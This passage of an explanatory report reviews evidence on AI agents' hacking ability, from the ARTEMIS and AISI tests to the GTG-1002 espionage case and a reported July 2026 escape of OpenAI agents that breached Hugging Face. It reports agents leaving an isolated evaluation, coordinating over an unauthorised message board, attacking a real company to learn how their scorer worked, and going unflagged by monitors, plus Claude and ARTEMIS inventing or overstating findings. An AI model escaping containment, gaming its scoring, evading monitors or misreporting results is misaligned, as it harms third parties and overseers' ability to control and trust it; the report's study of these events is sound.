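Participants earned points for each vulnerability based on how serious it was and how hard it was to find and exploit. The table shows the two ARTEMIS versions, three other agents, and three of the professionals, including the highest and lowest scorers.

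| Participant | Valid reports | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 of 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

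The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, and the GPT-5 version beat five. This is good evidence that the agents of 2025 could do useful work on a large, real network. But the sample was too small for significance tests, and the highest-scoring professional had done a lot of reconnaissance before the timed work began.

The scaffold made much more difference on the university network than on isolated tasks. GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of Cybench, a set of CTF exercises, with ARTEMIS and 45.9 percent with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. On the university network, it scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS and 19.4 with CyAgent. An isolated test would have given almost no indication of which system would do better on a real network.

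Incalmo obtained data on 37 of the 40 simulated networks in MHBench, but on a real network it stalled during early reconnaissance and reported no vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues attribute this to its rigid task structure. It ran with GPT-5, so an old model can't be the explanation. It may also have done worse because it accepted only a list of targets and not the instructions that most other agents received.

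However, the study provides little evidence about multi-host attack chains. Participants had to find and report vulnerabilities anywhere on the network, and no single target required them to pass through a series of hosts. The best professionals were more likely than ARTEMIS to use one weakness to get further into the network. ARTEMIS tended to report a finding at once and move on, and in one case it missed a more serious flaw on the same system.

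ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising weaknesses than exploiting them. Lin and colleagues picked four vulnerabilities that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. Given hints of varying detail, the GPT-5 version found each one at least once. Liu and colleagues had seen the same pattern on simulated targets. ARTEMIS also reported false successes, for example by treating an ordinary web server response as proof that a login had worked.

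Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional costs $60 an hour. The GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour, and the version that came second overall cost about $59.

Even on this live network, the defenders didn't behave normally. IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The results therefore address the objection that test networks are small and artificial, but they don't show how agents would perform against defenders who try to stop them.

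### AISI's test on its own cloud platform

AISI has also tested agents on a system that nobody had deliberately made vulnerable. For *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to attack a staging version of its research platform. The staging version had the same defences as the real platform but no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data or obtain credentials.

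The models found several serious flaws that AISI hadn't known about. In one case, a model chained five independent steps to reach other users' work and data, at a cost of less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. A strong model can therefore assemble an attack chain that nobody had planted deliberately, although AISI doesn't report how many attempts failed.

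People were involved to varying degrees. In one part of the exercise, an agent worked autonomously in an environment that AISI's staff had set up. In another, a security researcher directed the model and approved every action. Both methods found the flaw behind the five-step attack. AISI also asked models to review its source code, which produced the most reports of serious problems. Many of these problems were less serious than claimed or impossible to exploit, and checking them made this the method that needed the most human time.

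AISI's basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event, so an organisation can have a monitoring system and still have little chance of noticing an agent. AISI's more advanced monitoring flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use credentials and unexpected traffic. That could have warned defenders, but AISI doesn't describe anyone trying to stop the agent, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have acted in time.

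### An espionage campaign with human operators

The targets of real attacks haven't agreed to take part and may respond. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to try to break into organisations around the world. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and automated 80 to 90 percent of the work of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to preparing data for removal. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

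Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion campaign. Those decisions may have mattered more than their share of the work suggests. Deng and colleagues found that agents often fail by pursuing the wrong path, and in these campaigns a person could redirect the agent before it went too far.

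The operators also had to check the model's claims. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Agents had made similar false claims in tests, but a person who checks each important result can catch a false claim before later steps of the attack rely on it.

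The campaign shows that an agent could carry out most of a multi-stage attack on a real organisation in 2025, even though agents working alone mostly failed on simulated networks at the time. Help from human operators may explain much of that difference, but nobody ran the same campaign without them, so the results don't show that the agent would have failed alone.

The published evidence also comes mainly from Anthropic, which could see how the group used its model but could see less of the victims' networks. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 through its own service. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on private machines wouldn't be detected that way.

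In a later analysis, Anthropic counted 30 attack techniques in the campaign, roughly the number that many medium-risk attackers use. It still gave the campaign the maximum risk score of 100, because a count of techniques doesn't measure how much of the work an agent does by itself.

Known misuse may also lag behind what the strongest models can do. Anthropic (2026) describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that only one of them involved its Mythos-class or Fable models. Most of these cases therefore offer little evidence about the models that did best on cyber ranges.

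### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The harm that follows a model's release depends on developers' safeguards and attackers' choices as well as on the model's abilities. Some sceptics have argued from the lack of visible damage that the newest models are less dangerous than their scores imply. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported a version of this argument in June 2026: GPT-5.5 was about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its release hadn't led to a catastrophe. In July 2026, agents working without the usual safeguards broke into a real company.

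OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents got out and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Two models were involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that was responsible for most of the activity.

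The Hugging Face breach was a sustained, multi-stage attack across many hosts on a network that its owner was operating and defending. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face said the intruder gained access, obtained higher privileges and moved laterally through its internal systems. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production workers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories.

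No human directed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had started the evaluation and switched off some safeguards, but the agents were supposed to be solving other tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. In the GTG-1002 campaign, by contrast, people chose the targets and approved the main stages.

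The number of agents makes the intrusion very different from a run on a cyber range. METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents delegated some of their work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. According to METR, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

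Working together could help agents with several of the problems they have on long attacks. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of getting past an obstacle, at least one of 700 will almost certainly succeed, provided their attempts are independent. The successful agent can then tell the others how it did it. The shared messages also preserve information after an agent's run has ended or its context window has filled up. The intrusion is therefore strong evidence of what a large group of agents can do, but weaker evidence of what one agent can do with a fixed budget. It also can't be used to estimate a success rate, since it is a single case and became known because it succeeded.

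On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected unusual activity by agents in an earlier run of the same kind of evaluation, but the staff on duty decided the run could continue. After an outage and another alert on 5 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and took the service offline. OpenAI resumed its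 hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. Like the test with alias2-mini, these events show that a monitor alone is a poor substitute for an active defender.

It is unclear how much Hugging Face's response helped end the attack. METR reports that the activity wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and it doesn't know why so many ended at once. Its investigators had access to about 1,300 transcripts, so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the activity. If the runs had lasted longer, Hugging Face's defenders might have had a much harder job.
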